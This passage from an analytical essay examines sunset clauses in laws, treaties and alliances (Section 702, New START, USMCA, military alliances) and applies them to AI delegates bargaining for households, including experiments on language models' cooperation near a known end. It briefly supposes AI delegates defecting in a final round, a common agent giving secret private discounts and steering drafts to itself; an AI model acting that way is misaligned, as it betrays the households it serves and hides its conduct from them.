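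The 2024 act set the next end date at 20 April 2026. House leaders failed to get a five-year or 18-month renewal, and Congress settled for ten more days, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reports that Congress added six weeks on 30 April, with a House vote of 261 to 111. On 11 June the House failed to pass another short extension and left for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Section 702 lapsed the next day.

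Some members had long objected to the searches and wanted the FBI to get a warrant first, but the talks broke down over other issues. States Newsroom's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* (2026) reports that President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte to run the intelligence office temporarily stopped the negotiations, because Democrats thought Pulte unfit. Trump also made his support conditional on an election bill, according to *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026). As with the Texas plumbers, we can't tell much from the lapse about whether the people deciding wanted the law to end.

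The lapse did not stop the surveillance either. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force continue until they expire. The surveillance court upheld a similar clause in 2008, after the temporary law expired. It approved a year of collection on 17 March 2026, about five weeks before the April deadline, so the agencies can continue collecting until March 2027. Once the orders expire, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, so this requirement would presumably end most of the programme.

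Part of an alliance could outlast its mandate in the same way, without anyone planning it. If the common agent signed a two-year electricity contract for the households in the last week of its mandate, and it survived the lapse, the most important part of the arrangement would continue for another full term. Some carry-over is sensible because it avoids the sudden stop that Madison feared, but the terms would have to limit how long it can last, and probably also what the agent may sign shortly before the deadline.

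The two sides disagreed about how dangerous a lapse would be. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes the Joint Chiefs of Staff as saying that losing the power would "significantly impair U.S. security." Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union told States Newsroom that such warnings were a way to get members to vote for something they might otherwise dislike. Leaving the vote until the last minute also makes it easier to refuse amendments. Senator Chuck Grassley replied that companies might go to court and interrupt collection, at least temporarily. No source reports such an interruption, so the milder forecast looks more accurate so far.

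The argument has since moved to which Congress should decide. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to restore the section before the members elected in November take their seats. In a letter presented in Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), a coalition opposes adding the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. The coalition expects a better chance of a warrant requirement in the new Congress. The question was still open as of 18 November.

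### Asking voters about a constitution

Fourteen American states must ask their voters every 10 to 20 years whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution. This resembles Jefferson's milder proposal of 1816, because the constitution stays in force whatever the answer. Rhode Island's voters said yes in 1984. Over the next forty years, none of these required votes led to a convention. In New York in 2017, more than four in five of those who answered voted no.

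These votes do not prove that people are satisfied, because a convention can usually propose changes to anything, and a voter who wants one reform may vote no for fear of the others. In New York, public-sector unions campaigned against a convention partly because it might weaken their members' pension protections.

Some results have also depended on how states count voters who skip the question. In Hawaii's 1996 vote on whether to hold a constitutional convention, about 164,000 people voted yes and 160,000 voted no, but some 45,000 left the question blank. The state's supreme court included the blank ballots in the total, so the yes votes fell short of a majority. In Maryland in 2010, 54 per cent of those who answered the same question said yes, but the state required a majority of everyone who voted in the election. Both states would have had a convention if they had counted only yes and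 no votes.

National constitutions tend to be short-lived even without an expiry date. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied constitutions written since 1789 and put the typical lifespan at 19 years. The match with Jefferson's figure is a coincidence, since most of these constitutions fell to coups, wars and changes of regime. The scholars found that constitutions last longer when they are easier to amend, when more groups take part in them and when they are more detailed. The finding on amendment matters for the households because members have less need to end an alliance if they can change its terms.

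### Learning or extracting favours

Legal scholars disagree about whether expiry dates improve legislation. Jacob Gersen defends them in *Temporary Legislation* (2007), arguing that legislators who know little about a problem can pass a law for a few years, observe its effects and decide again with better information. A mistake does less harm because the law ends without anyone having to repeal it. Gersen thinks expiry dates are especially useful after a shock such as a terrorist attack, when legislators may overestimate the danger and pass a law they would later regret.

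Rebecca Kysar is much more sceptical in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) and *Lasting Legislation* (2011). Her main example is the tax code. If a tax break expires every year or two, the businesses that benefit have to keep lobbying for it and contributing to campaigns, so legislators have a reason to keep it temporary. An end date can also make a tax break look cheaper in official forecasts, because forecasters assume it will end on schedule. For example, Congress created the research tax credit in 1981 as a temporary measure, extended it more than a dozen times, often after it had expired, and made it permanent only in 2015. Until then, companies had to plan long research projects around a credit that might disappear.

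The two accounts are compatible because they depend on different conditions. Gersen's applies when someone gathers evidence during the term and legislators will act on it. Kysar's applies when a few beneficiaries have a lot to lose and decision-makers can gain by keeping them unsure of renewal. Section 702 fits both, because Congress used several renewals to correct known problems, and in 2026 politicians used the deadline to bargain over an appointment and an election law.

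The households would not collect campaign contributions, but a large member could still sell its vote. Suppose a housing company controls the votes of 2,000 flats, and renewal needs 6,667 of the 10,000 votes. If the company refuses, the alliance needs the support of 83 per cent of everyone else. The common agent might well offer the company a private discount in return for its vote. Any rule that lets a minority block renewal creates this opportunity, and the minority can charge more when a lapse would be painful.

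### Who decides, on what evidence, and at what cost

| Case | Who decides | Independent evidence | If nobody acts | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas agencies | The legislature | Published staff review and public hearings | The agency has a year to wind up | Renewal with changes; about one in five closes or merges |
| National emergencies | The president, who holds the powers | None required | The emergency powers end | Renewal year after year |
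| Section 702 | Congress | Court rulings and watchdog reports, some of them secret | Existing orders run for up to a year | Four renewals, two short extensions, then a lapse |
| Research tax credit | Congress | No regular review required | Companies lose the credit, usually until Congress restores it | Repeated extension, then permanence |
| Convention questions | The voters | Varies by state | The constitution stays in force | No convention |

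Five cases are too few to separate the effects of these features, especially since the cases differ in many other ways. The clearest contrast is between Texas and the national emergencies. In Texas, the agency under review does not vote on its own survival, and legislators receive a study by outsiders. The president can renew an emergency without anyone's agreement or an outside assessment. This difference probably affects how often agencies and emergencies end, although closing a small licensing board is also much easier than lifting sanctions on a hostile state.

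Evidence seems more likely to change an arrangement than to end it. Texas usually continues an agency with changes, and Congress did the same with Section 702 until 2026. Members of Congress had to decide on Section 702 without some basic facts. Hamadanchy says that administrations of both parties have refused to disclose how many Americans' communications the intelligence agencies collect. Members of an alliance could be in the same position if their common agent reported the savings but not what suppliers had learned from the members' data.

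If a lapse would do serious harm, the people who decide are likely to renew even a bad arrangement, and anyone who can block renewal gains bargaining power. They can more easily refuse to renew when a lapse would do little harm, but some may then stop paying attention. Texas gives its agencies a year to wind up, which is a reasonable compromise because it leaves time to correct an accidental lapse without restoring the agency for a full term.

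Most of these clauses leave the decision to a small group of professionals who know the date and have staff to remind them. Even so, Texas nearly lost its plumbing board and the White House missed a renewal by two months. The households would be more like the voters in Hawaii, where 45,000 people cast ballots but left the question blank. Under a sunset clause, failing to answer would help to end the alliance. The high renewal rates of government powers are therefore a poor guide to what ten thousand busy households would do, and an alliance may be more likely to lapse by mistake than the public record suggests.

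## How have fixed-term treaties and alliances between states fared?

A legislature can pass a law again if it lapses by mistake, but states have no legislature above them, so they can restore an expired treaty only by agreeing to it again. Treaties are therefore a closer model than licensing boards for an alliance of delegates, because in both, independent parties pool some of their powers and have to decide together whether to continue. As before, the comparisons with the ten thousand households are analogies.

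### Insurance against an unknown future

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty with no clause about its ending runs indefinitely and is presumed not to allow withdrawal. But states usually set a finite term, as the political scientist Barbara Koremenos reports in *The Continent of International Law*. In her random sample of 234 agreements that states concluded between 1925 and 2004, over 80 per cent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones had finite terms.

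Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, explains the end date as a kind of insurance. States cannot foresee how the benefits of an agreement will shift, and some would refuse to sign if they might be stuck with a bad deal for ever. Suppose that two coffee-growing countries each gain 10 million dollars a year from a deal on export quotas. In five years a crop disease will hit one of them, though nobody knows which. From then on, the old quotas would bring the healthy country 30 million a year and cost the other 10 million. If the deal has no end date, the lucky country has no reason to change it. If it expires after five years, neither country gets anything without a new deal, so they might split the 20 million evenly, less a cost $c$ to each for the new talks. A country prefers the end date if

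$$u(10-c) > \tfrac{1}{2}u(30)+\tfrac{1}{2}u(-10)$$

where $u$ is the value it puts on each outcome. The average is 10 million either way, so a country that cares only about averages would never pay $c$. A country that dreads the loss might pay a good deal. Koremenos derives the same pattern formally: finite terms become more attractive as uncertainty and aversion to risk increase, and less attractive as they become more costly. The sample strongly supports this.

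Uncertainty about an agreement can come from outside shocks or from the difficulty of judging how the agreement works before the parties have tried it. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) counts both kinds, and found a high degree of one or the other in about 60 per cent of the agreements in its sample. An alliance of AI agents would probably have both, since prices change and few households could predict how well a common agent would bargain for them.

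Her best example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and steady the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries with fast-growing production wanted room to expand. A permanent division would have been very hard to agree on, but all could accept a temporary one. Later agreements changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. The United States, which paid the higher price to keep Latin America on its side in the Cold War, would probably not have joined for an indefinite period.

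Koremenos counts the eventual end of the coffee quotas as a success because the problems behind them had been solved. Many growers would have disagreed, since coffee prices fell by about half within months after the members failed to agree on new quotas in 1989. An end date protects a party that wants to leave, but it harms those who still need the arrangement.

Still, the lifespan of a single treaty is a poor measure of commitment. The coffee agreements were each short, but cooperation under them lasted for more than 25 years. Some treaties of indefinite duration last because they require little of their parties, which Koremenos thinks is true of many human rights agreements that the United States has ratified. Likewise, an alliance of households that ended every two years and restarted on revised terms might do more for its members than a permanent one with vague promises.

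End dates also seem to make agreements easier to reach. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2014), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, used a random sample of agreements and found that negotiations took twice as long when the agreement had no finite term. Their explanation is that a party has more reason to hold out for better terms if it will be bound by them for longer. They see a trade-off between quick talks and a potentially more durable agreement. Renewals may also use up the time saved. If a permanent treaty takes two years to negotiate and a ten-year treaty takes one, the ten-year treaty will have taken more negotiating time by its third round, unless renewals go faster than the original talks.

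### How 304 military alliances ended

The best evidence on how alliances end comes from *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006), a manuscript on 304 bilateral military alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. Its data run to the end of 2001.

| How the alliance ended | Number | Share | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member broke a major term or abandoned the alliance early | 105 | 34% | 8.8 years |
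| The members agreed on different main obligations | 75 | 25% | 14.3 years |
| It ended on schedule | 47 | 16% | 7.9 years |
| A member lost its independence, usually by conquest | 33 | 11% | 11.2 years |
| None of these by the end of 2001 | 44 | 15% | – |

Only about one alliance in six ended on schedule, and not all of these had achieved their purpose. Leeds and Savun include alliances that a member no longer valued but kept until the term ran out, then declined to renew. If an alliance needed active renewal and they found no record of what happened, they assumed that it ended on its expiry date. Their figures don't show how often alliances were renewed, because they don't count an unchanged renewal as an ending. However, 17 of the 44 alliances in the last row were replaced by new ones with the same main obligations, which is much like renewal.

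To estimate what an end date does, Leeds and Savun used a model in which an alliance runs several risks at once, such as violation and renegotiation. Each risk has a hazard rate, roughly the chance that an alliance still in force will end in that way in the coming year. A specified term raised the hazard of renegotiation by 168 per cent, which follows from the model's coefficient of 0.987:

$$e^{0.987}\approx 2.68$$

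The estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of 0.494 and a 95 per cent confidence interval that runs from almost no increase to a sevenfold one. End dates had no significant effect on violation in the model. They therefore appear to help allies revise their bargain, but there is no good evidence that they stop allies from breaking it.

Even the result on renegotiation may not show the effect of end dates. Leeds and Savun's category of alliances with a specified term covers 70 per cent of the sample and includes alliances that only set conditions for ending. States that expect to revise their terms may also be the ones that choose an end date, so the expectation rather than the date could explain the revisions. Leeds and Savun acknowledge that they cannot separate these two explanations.

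Changes after signing had clearer effects. The risk of an alliance ending early, through violation or renegotiation, rose by 88 per cent after either member's share of world power changed by more than a tenth, and by 53 per cent after either member's political system changed markedly. This supports asking households again when circumstances change.

Leeds and Savun found that the hazard of an alliance being violated about doubled as military coordination went from the lowest level to the highest, although they had expected joint commands or bases to make alliances harder to abandon. They have no firm explanation, but suggest that ambitious plans may fail early because allies disagree over how to carry them out. Syria and Libya agreed on complete military integration in 1980 and soon fell out over it. Agreements that also covered matters such as trade had a 62 per cent lower hazard of violation.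 The finding on military coordination gives delegates that are thinking of merging at least a reason to doubt that it will keep them loyal to one another.

### The promised conference and the permanent extension

A scheduled review may never take place, even if no one votes against it. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, many smaller states disliked the veto that the United Nations Charter gave to the five permanent members of the Security Council. The Charter gave them a chance to revisit it by requiring the General Assembly to consider calling a review conference if none had taken place within ten years. In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold the conference "at an appropriate time" and set up a committee to choose the date. The committee never settled on one, and the conference has still not taken place.

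The UN Charter stayed in force without a review conference, so the states that liked it had no reason to hurry. A conference could not have removed the veto anyway unless all five permanent members of the Security Council ratified the change. Members did enlarge the Council in 1965, but through the ordinary amendment procedure.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, set a much firmer date for deciding its future. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons while they pursue disarmament, and the other parties promise not to acquire any. The United States and the Soviet Union had wanted the treaty to last indefinitely, but West Germany, Italy and other states did not want to give up the nuclear option forever when they could not foresee future conditions. The compromise was a conference after 25 years, where a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the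 treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, without the option of letting it end.

Before the May 1995 decision on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Canada collected signatures from well over half of the parties in favour of an indefinite extension. The conference then adopted the extension without a formal vote. In return, the states without nuclear weapons got a stronger review process, a commitment to complete a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996, and a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Countries finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East zone does not exist. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without agreement on substance.

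States without nuclear weapons could use the end date to bargain only once. If they had chosen a series of fixed periods, they could have demanded progress on disarmament at each renewal, but each deadline would also have put at risk a treaty that protects them from nuclear-armed neighbours. Many of them reasonably preferred permanence. Members of a buying group have much less to fear from a lapse, so they have less reason to give up periodic renewal. If a simple renewal vote can also abolish the expiry date, members may permanently end periodic consent after a single good year.

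### New START runs out

The United States and Russia signed New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed inspections. It was to run for ten years from February 2011, with an option to extend it by up to five years. The two governments agreed to the full five years in 2021, two days before the deadline. The treaty did not provide for another extension. Any successor would need new negotiations and, if it were a treaty, the consent of the US Senate.

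Parts of the treaty stopped working years before it expired. Inspections ended in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the limits. President Putin later offered to observe them for a year after expiry if the United States did the same, as Mamrov (2026) recalls in *Гатилов*, a report for a Russian state broadcaster. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), the United States wanted a better agreement that would include China.

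New START's expiry in February 2026 left the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on strategic weapons for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein (2026) point out in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. They mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After six months, Kommersant's source knew of no dialogue. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman said in late September that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take a long time. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but this is far short of agreeing on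 a new limit.

Russian officials blame Washington for the lapse, but Russia had suspended the treaty three years earlier. Both governments had known the expiry date for five years, yet they did not agree on a successor. A deadline puts little pressure on a party that can tolerate what happens when it passes or expects better terms later. The damage from the lapse may also be gradual. Mamrov quotes a Russian diplomat as saying that the United States had not yet spoken of adding warheads, but had confirmed that it was ready to use its reserve capacity and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons.

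If the households adopted a non-renewable term, they would have to start work on a successor agreement long before the last month. They would also need someone other than the common agent to draft it, since the agent might prefer that its own draft be the only one available at the deadline.

### Not renewed, but still in force

The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) has a much softer clause. During the negotiations, the United States asked for the agreement to end after five years unless all three countries renewed it, and Canada and Mexico refused. The three countries settled on a term of 16 years from July 2020, with a joint review after six. If all three confirm at the review that they want to continue, a new 16-year term begins. As long as they do so every six years, the end is never less than ten years away. If any country declines, the three hold a review every year and can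 still agree to an extension then or at any other time, as the Wilson Center notes in *What ‘Not Renewed’ Means*.

Robert Lighthizer, who negotiated the USMCA for the United States, argued that its joint reviews give Congress more oversight than it has over "eternal" trade agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review*. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *USMCA review reviewed* describes the design as an attempt to combine regular accountability with the certainty investors want.

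At the first joint review of the USMCA, on 1 July 2026, Canada and Mexico agreed to extend the agreement, but the United States did not. A statement from the US trade representative's office, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026), says the agreement "is not renewed" but remains in force. All rights and obligations still apply, according to the law firm White & Case in *USMCA 2026 Joint Review*. Without an extension, the agreement will expire in 2036, as CBS News reports in *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico*.

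Mexico's economy minister, Marcelo Ebrard, had said a week earlier that the worst case was ten more years of the agreement, according to Xinhua's *Mexico to formally seek 16-year USMCA extension* (2026). This was too optimistic, at least for Canada, because a member can lose much of what it joined for while an agreement remains in force. Percival (2026) reports in *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* that the Canadian government walked away from formal trade talks in August and that the United States then imposed tariffs on billions of dollars' worth of Canadian goods. Canada retaliated.

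By late November, US trade representative Jamieson Greer thought the US and Canada were fairly close to a deal, but Canadian officials told Percival that key elements were still unresolved (*Trump administration signals opening for Canada trade deal*, 2026). Greer had also said he wanted interim agreements with both Canada and Mexico before the end of the year.

The soft clause did prevent an accidental lapse, and companies have ten years' warning instead of a sudden stop. But it also meant the United States could decline to renew, keep the existing agreement and use the uncertainty to press for better terms. Canada, which sends most of its exports to the United States, had more to lose from that uncertainty. The housing company with 2,000 votes could do much the same to the other households if the alliance carried on for years after a failed renewal. A short wind-up period would limit this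 tactic but bring back some of the risk of an accidental lapse.

### Delegates as diplomats

Most of these results are hard to carry over from states to households. Every alliance in Leeds and Savun's data has two members, and each knows that its own refusal will end the alliance. In a vote of ten thousand households, one answer hardly ever changes the result, so a busy household has little reason to study the question, and it would have even less in an alliance with millions of members. Governments also employ people to watch their partners and can often detect a broken promise, but a household would probably never learn that the common agent had given someone else a private discount.

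The main benefit of an end date in the treaty research, the chance to revise the bargain, is especially doubtful for an agreement among ten thousand households. Two foreign ministries can rewrite a text together, but that many households would more likely get a finished text to accept or reject, and whoever drafted it would decide which revisions they could choose from.

Capable delegates could change this by reading the proposed terms, comparing them with those of rival alliances and bargaining over amendments while their households slept. The number of parties would then matter less than whether each household knew what its delegate was asking for. Governments also need to know what their negotiators are asking for. According to Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed*, American law requires the trade representative to report to Congress at least 180 days before the six-year USMCA review. The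 report must cover whether the United States should agree to an extension, what it will recommend and whom the office consulted. After a refusal to extend, another report is due at least 70 days before each annual review. A household could reasonably ask its delegate for a much shorter report, early enough to overrule the delegate.

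## Does a known end date weaken cooperation?

Leeds and Savun found no significant effect of end dates on how often military allies broke their promises. Game theory still gives a reason to expect trouble near the end of a term, because allies who will never deal with each other again cannot punish a betrayal. The evidence for this comes from simple games played by people and, more recently, by language models, so applying it to alliances of AI agents requires some extrapolation.

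### Unravelling from the last round

Suppose the delegates of two households look for cheap offers every month. Each can share everything it finds, or keep its best offers to itself while using what the other shares. If both share, each household gains 3 points, and if both hold back, each gains 1. If only one shares, its household gets 0 and the other gets 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by holding back, whether or not the other shares, although both would be better off if both shared. Game theorists call sharing cooperation and holding back defection.

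If the two delegates expect to meet every month with no known end date, one that defects today risks losing the other's help later. Now suppose both know that the arrangement ends after four months. In month four there is no later help to lose, so both defect. In month three, both can foresee that cooperating won't earn them cooperation in month four, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to months two and one. This reasoning, called backward induction, predicts no cooperation in a game with a known last round, however long the game is.

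### A term that may be renewed

Under a sunset clause, though, the households may renew. The following calculation is only an illustration of how much this can matter. The monthly payoffs are $T=5$ for defecting alone, $R=3$ for mutual cooperation, $P=1$ for mutual defection and $S=0$ for cooperating alone. Each term lasts $N=4$ months, after which the households renew with probability $r$. The delegates value a point next month at $d=0.9$ of a point now. If either delegate defects, both defect from then on. If the households don't renew, both delegates get $P$ every month afterward.

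Cooperation is therefore worth $R-P=2$ extra points in every month that it lasts. To value a whole term from its first month, multiply this by

$$A=1+d+d^2+d^3=\frac{1-d^N}{1-d}=3.439$$

which gives about 6.88 points. If the households renew, another such term begins four months later, so the value $V$ of cooperation at the start of a term includes a discounted chance of the same value again:

$$V=(R-P)A+r\,d^N V \quad\Rightarrow\quad V=\frac{(R-P)A}{1-r\,d^N}$$

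In the last month of a term, a delegate that defects gains $T-R=2$ points at once. It gives up the next term, which would start a month later with probability $r$ and is therefore worth $d\,r\,V$ now. Cooperation can hold if the loss is at least as large as the gain:

$$\frac{d\,r\,(R-P)\,A}{1-r\,d^N}\geq T-R$$

With these numbers, $r$ must be at least about 0.27. Cooperation is easier to sustain in earlier months, because an agent that betrays then also loses the rest of the current term. If each term lasted only one month, $A$ would be 1 and $r$ would have to be at least about 0.56, because each renewal would bring only one more month of cooperation.

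So a modest chance of renewal can be enough to keep cooperation from unravelling, at least when the gain from betrayal is not too large. If a delegate could get 8 points by defecting alone instead of 5, the households would have to be about 53 per cent likely to renew. Even certain renewal would not deter a single betrayal that gained more than 18 points, the value of all future cooperation.

Cooperation depends on how likely the delegates think renewal is. A delegate that reads its household's messages may know months before the vote that the household will refuse. From then on, the delegate is again playing a game with a known end, and cooperation may unravel.

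The example also has only two players, who see each other's moves. In an alliance of 10,000, nobody may notice that one delegate is holding offers back. If all the others stopped cooperating in response, they would punish thousands of innocent households. A large alliance would need a way to detect and expel individual cheats, but expulsion is a weak threat in the last month.

### How people play

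Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested the effect of a known end on 390 students, who played for money. Some knew that a game would last one, two or four rounds. For others, a four-sided die rolled after each round decided whether the game continued. With a three-in-four chance of continuing, these games had an expected length of four rounds, the same as the longest fixed games.

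Once the students had some practice, those who knew the game would last four rounds cooperated 35 per cent of the time in the first round and 11 per cent in the last, about as rarely as in a one-round game. When a die roll decided whether the game continued after each round, students cooperated 46 per cent of the time in the first round and 35 per cent in the fourth. Both games had the same expected length at the start, so the known end itself seems to have reduced cooperation.

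The students also responded to payoffs roughly as the theory predicts. Dal Bó compared two games with a one-in-two chance of continuing. In one, the future loss was slightly too small to deter betrayal, and both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds. In the other, the loss was just large enough, and both cooperated in 19 per cent. Cooperation therefore often fails even when the loss is large enough to deter betrayal. Two players who expect each other to defect have no reason to start cooperating.

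People move towards backward induction only gradually, however. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one in which students played up to 30 games of four or eight rounds each. Players gradually settled on cooperating until a certain round and defecting from then on. With experience they began defecting earlier, but the change was slow. At the end of the experiment, close to 90 per cent of players in the eight-round game with the milder payoffs still cooperated in the first round.

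Embrey and colleagues explain much of the early cooperation by comparing its value with its risk. In the four-month example, without renewal or discounting, a delegate that cooperates until its partner defects, then defects for good, earns 12 points against a partner that plays the same way. Defecting throughout would earn 8 against that partner. Against a partner that always defects, starting with cooperation earns 3 points and defecting throughout earns 4. Starting with cooperation is therefore better if the delegate thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that its partner will reciprocate. With eight months, the threshold falls to one in 13.

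In one experiment, people cooperated at similar rates in the first round of a four-round game and an eight-round game that had the same balance between the value and the risk of cooperating. The number of rounds seems to matter mainly because it changes what cooperation is worth, not because people find it harder to reason backward from the last round when there are more rounds.

Households that renew every two years would get little practice at exploiting the end of a term, but their AI delegates could get far more, because developers can train and test them on thousands of simulated terms.

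### How language models play

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) ran Dal Bó's design on six language models, using one of his two sets of payoffs. The table gives the share of cooperative choices.

| What the players knew | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| The game has one round | 10% | 16% |
| The chance of another round is zero | 9% | 33% |
| The game has two rounds | 10% | 21% |
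| The chance of another round is one in two | 27% | 38% |
| The game has four rounds | 21% | 24% |
| The chance of another round is three in four | 38% | 38% |

On average the models, like people, cooperated more when the end was uncertain, with a three-in-four chance of another round, than when they knew there would be four rounds. Almost all of the difference comes from two Claude models. Claude 3.5's cooperation rate rose from 31 to 99 per cent and Claude 3.7's from 41 to 66. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated less when the end was uncertain, and the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever cooperated.

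The models also reacted more to the wording than to the odds. They cooperated twice as often when the prompt gave a zero chance of another round as when it described a single round, though these are the same game. Raising the chance from one in two to three in four made no difference. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, similarly found that the effect of repetition barely depended on the probability of continuing. If delegates behave like this, the 27 per cent threshold matters little, and merely mentioning possible renewal may account for most of the increase in cooperation.

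Newer models differ even more from one another. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on games that included a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the example above and an announced end after ten rounds. Across the ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people in similar experiments. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round.

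Gemini's pattern fits a player that takes one step of backward induction and stops. In an alliance, the household it represented would gain in the last month at the expense of any household whose delegate cooperated to the end.

A delegate's good conduct in one term may also be a poor guide to its conduct in the next if its developer updates the model in between. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8 to 57 per cent in Google's Flash models.

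Some models seem to cooperate less when a game has a fixed end, without cutting back further when they reach the last round. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used a game in which four players can each put up to 20 tokens into a common pot. The largest model, a version of Qwen 2.5, gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. But in the fixed-length game, it gave about as much in the last round as before, even when the prompt identified that round as the last. Smaller models' contributions didn't depend on whether the game had a fixed end.

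Other models mention how soon the game may end but then disregard it. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), an OpenAI model noted a 75 per cent chance that the game would end after the round but kept cooperating to build trust.

The effect of a known end date also depends on the kind of cooperation. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) showed 21 versions of small open models the same record of past play and told them either that this was the final round or that there was a 99 per cent chance of another. In a game about a shared resource that players can overuse, the models held back 44 per cent of the time in the final round and 59 per cent when another round was likely. In a game about contributing to a common pot, what the models were told made almost no difference on average.

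They also found that trained models cooperated less when they could see forty past rounds instead of two, perhaps because old betrayals kept provoking new ones. A renewal that cleared the record of minor grievances might therefore help, but nobody has tested this.

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that models cooperated about nine times in ten throughout a game when they did not know it would stop after 15 rounds. An alliance could hardly hide its expiry date from its delegates, but it could make the date less salient by changing their instructions. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) found in *SODE* that a short reminder to maximise the total payoff over all rounds made several reasoning models more willing to reciprocate. It is unclear whether such a reminder would still help in a known last round.

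All these models are older or much smaller than the best ones available in late 2026, and the trends differ too much between developers to extrapolate safely. An alliance would have to test its own delegates and retest them after each update.

### Bargaining and racing before renewal

Even delegates that never cheat may behave differently as renewal approaches, because they will soon have to bargain over new terms. Fin Moorhouse discusses this problem in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) for deals between great powers that do not yet know which of them will gain most from advanced AI. He considers staged renegotiation, in which the parties might at first divide only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years and commit to negotiating the rest near the end of that period.

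A fixed term limits the damage from a bad deal, which helps if the parties do not fully understand the AI advice they get or expect their own values to change. Moorhouse suggests that a provision for review after 30 years arguably made the 1959 Antarctic Treaty feasible.

The drawback of a fixed end date is that whoever is stronger at renewal will get better terms. In Moorhouse's numerical example, the United States and China compete for 10,000 units of resources, the loser keeps one unit, and each side values every tenfold increase equally. At even odds, both would gladly accept an equal split. If the odds have moved to 99 to 1 by the time they negotiate, the stronger side will accept no less than about 91 per cent. A short deal therefore protects whichever side falls behind much less than a long one signed at even odds. Both sides can foresee this, so they may race for the stronger position,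 and the original deal may break down before it expires.

The same can happen on a small scale. Suppose two regional alliances of households save a million euros a year by buying together. Each could save 200,000 alone, and they split the remaining 600,000 equally, so each gets 500,000. Before renewal, one region spends 50,000 a year on a better negotiating agent of its own, which would let it save 400,000 alone. If they split the savings by the same rule, that region now gets 600,000 and the other 400,000. If both regions buy such an agent, each gets 500,000 again but has spent 50,000, so the race is itself a prisoner's dilemma.

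Moorhouse also argues that cooperation between rivals can last only if no single betrayal is decisive, which is the same limit as the 18 points in the earlier example. If a merged agent held every household's money and records, one betrayal could be worth more than all future cooperation. Neither having a renewal date nor omitting one would then protect the households.

### Why invest in something that may end?

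An approaching end date also discourages spending on things that pay off slowly. The shared batteries described earlier cost each household 300 euros and save it 60 euros a year. Suppose they last ten years, but the savings stop if the alliance lapses. If the alliance buys them at the start of a two-year term, they pay for themselves on average only if each renewal is at least 64 per cent likely. The required likelihood rises to 72 per cent halfway through the term and 78 per cent just before the vote. A sensible alliance might therefore delay the purchase until after the vote, even if most households want both the batteries and the alliance.

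Farmers behave similarly when they may lose their land. In *Hazards of Expropriation* (2002), Jacoby, Li and Rozelle studied Chinese villages that periodically reassigned plots. Farmers at higher risk of losing a plot used less organic fertiliser, which improves the soil for several years. But the economists estimated that secure tenure would have brought only small gains, so underinvestment can occur without doing much economic harm.

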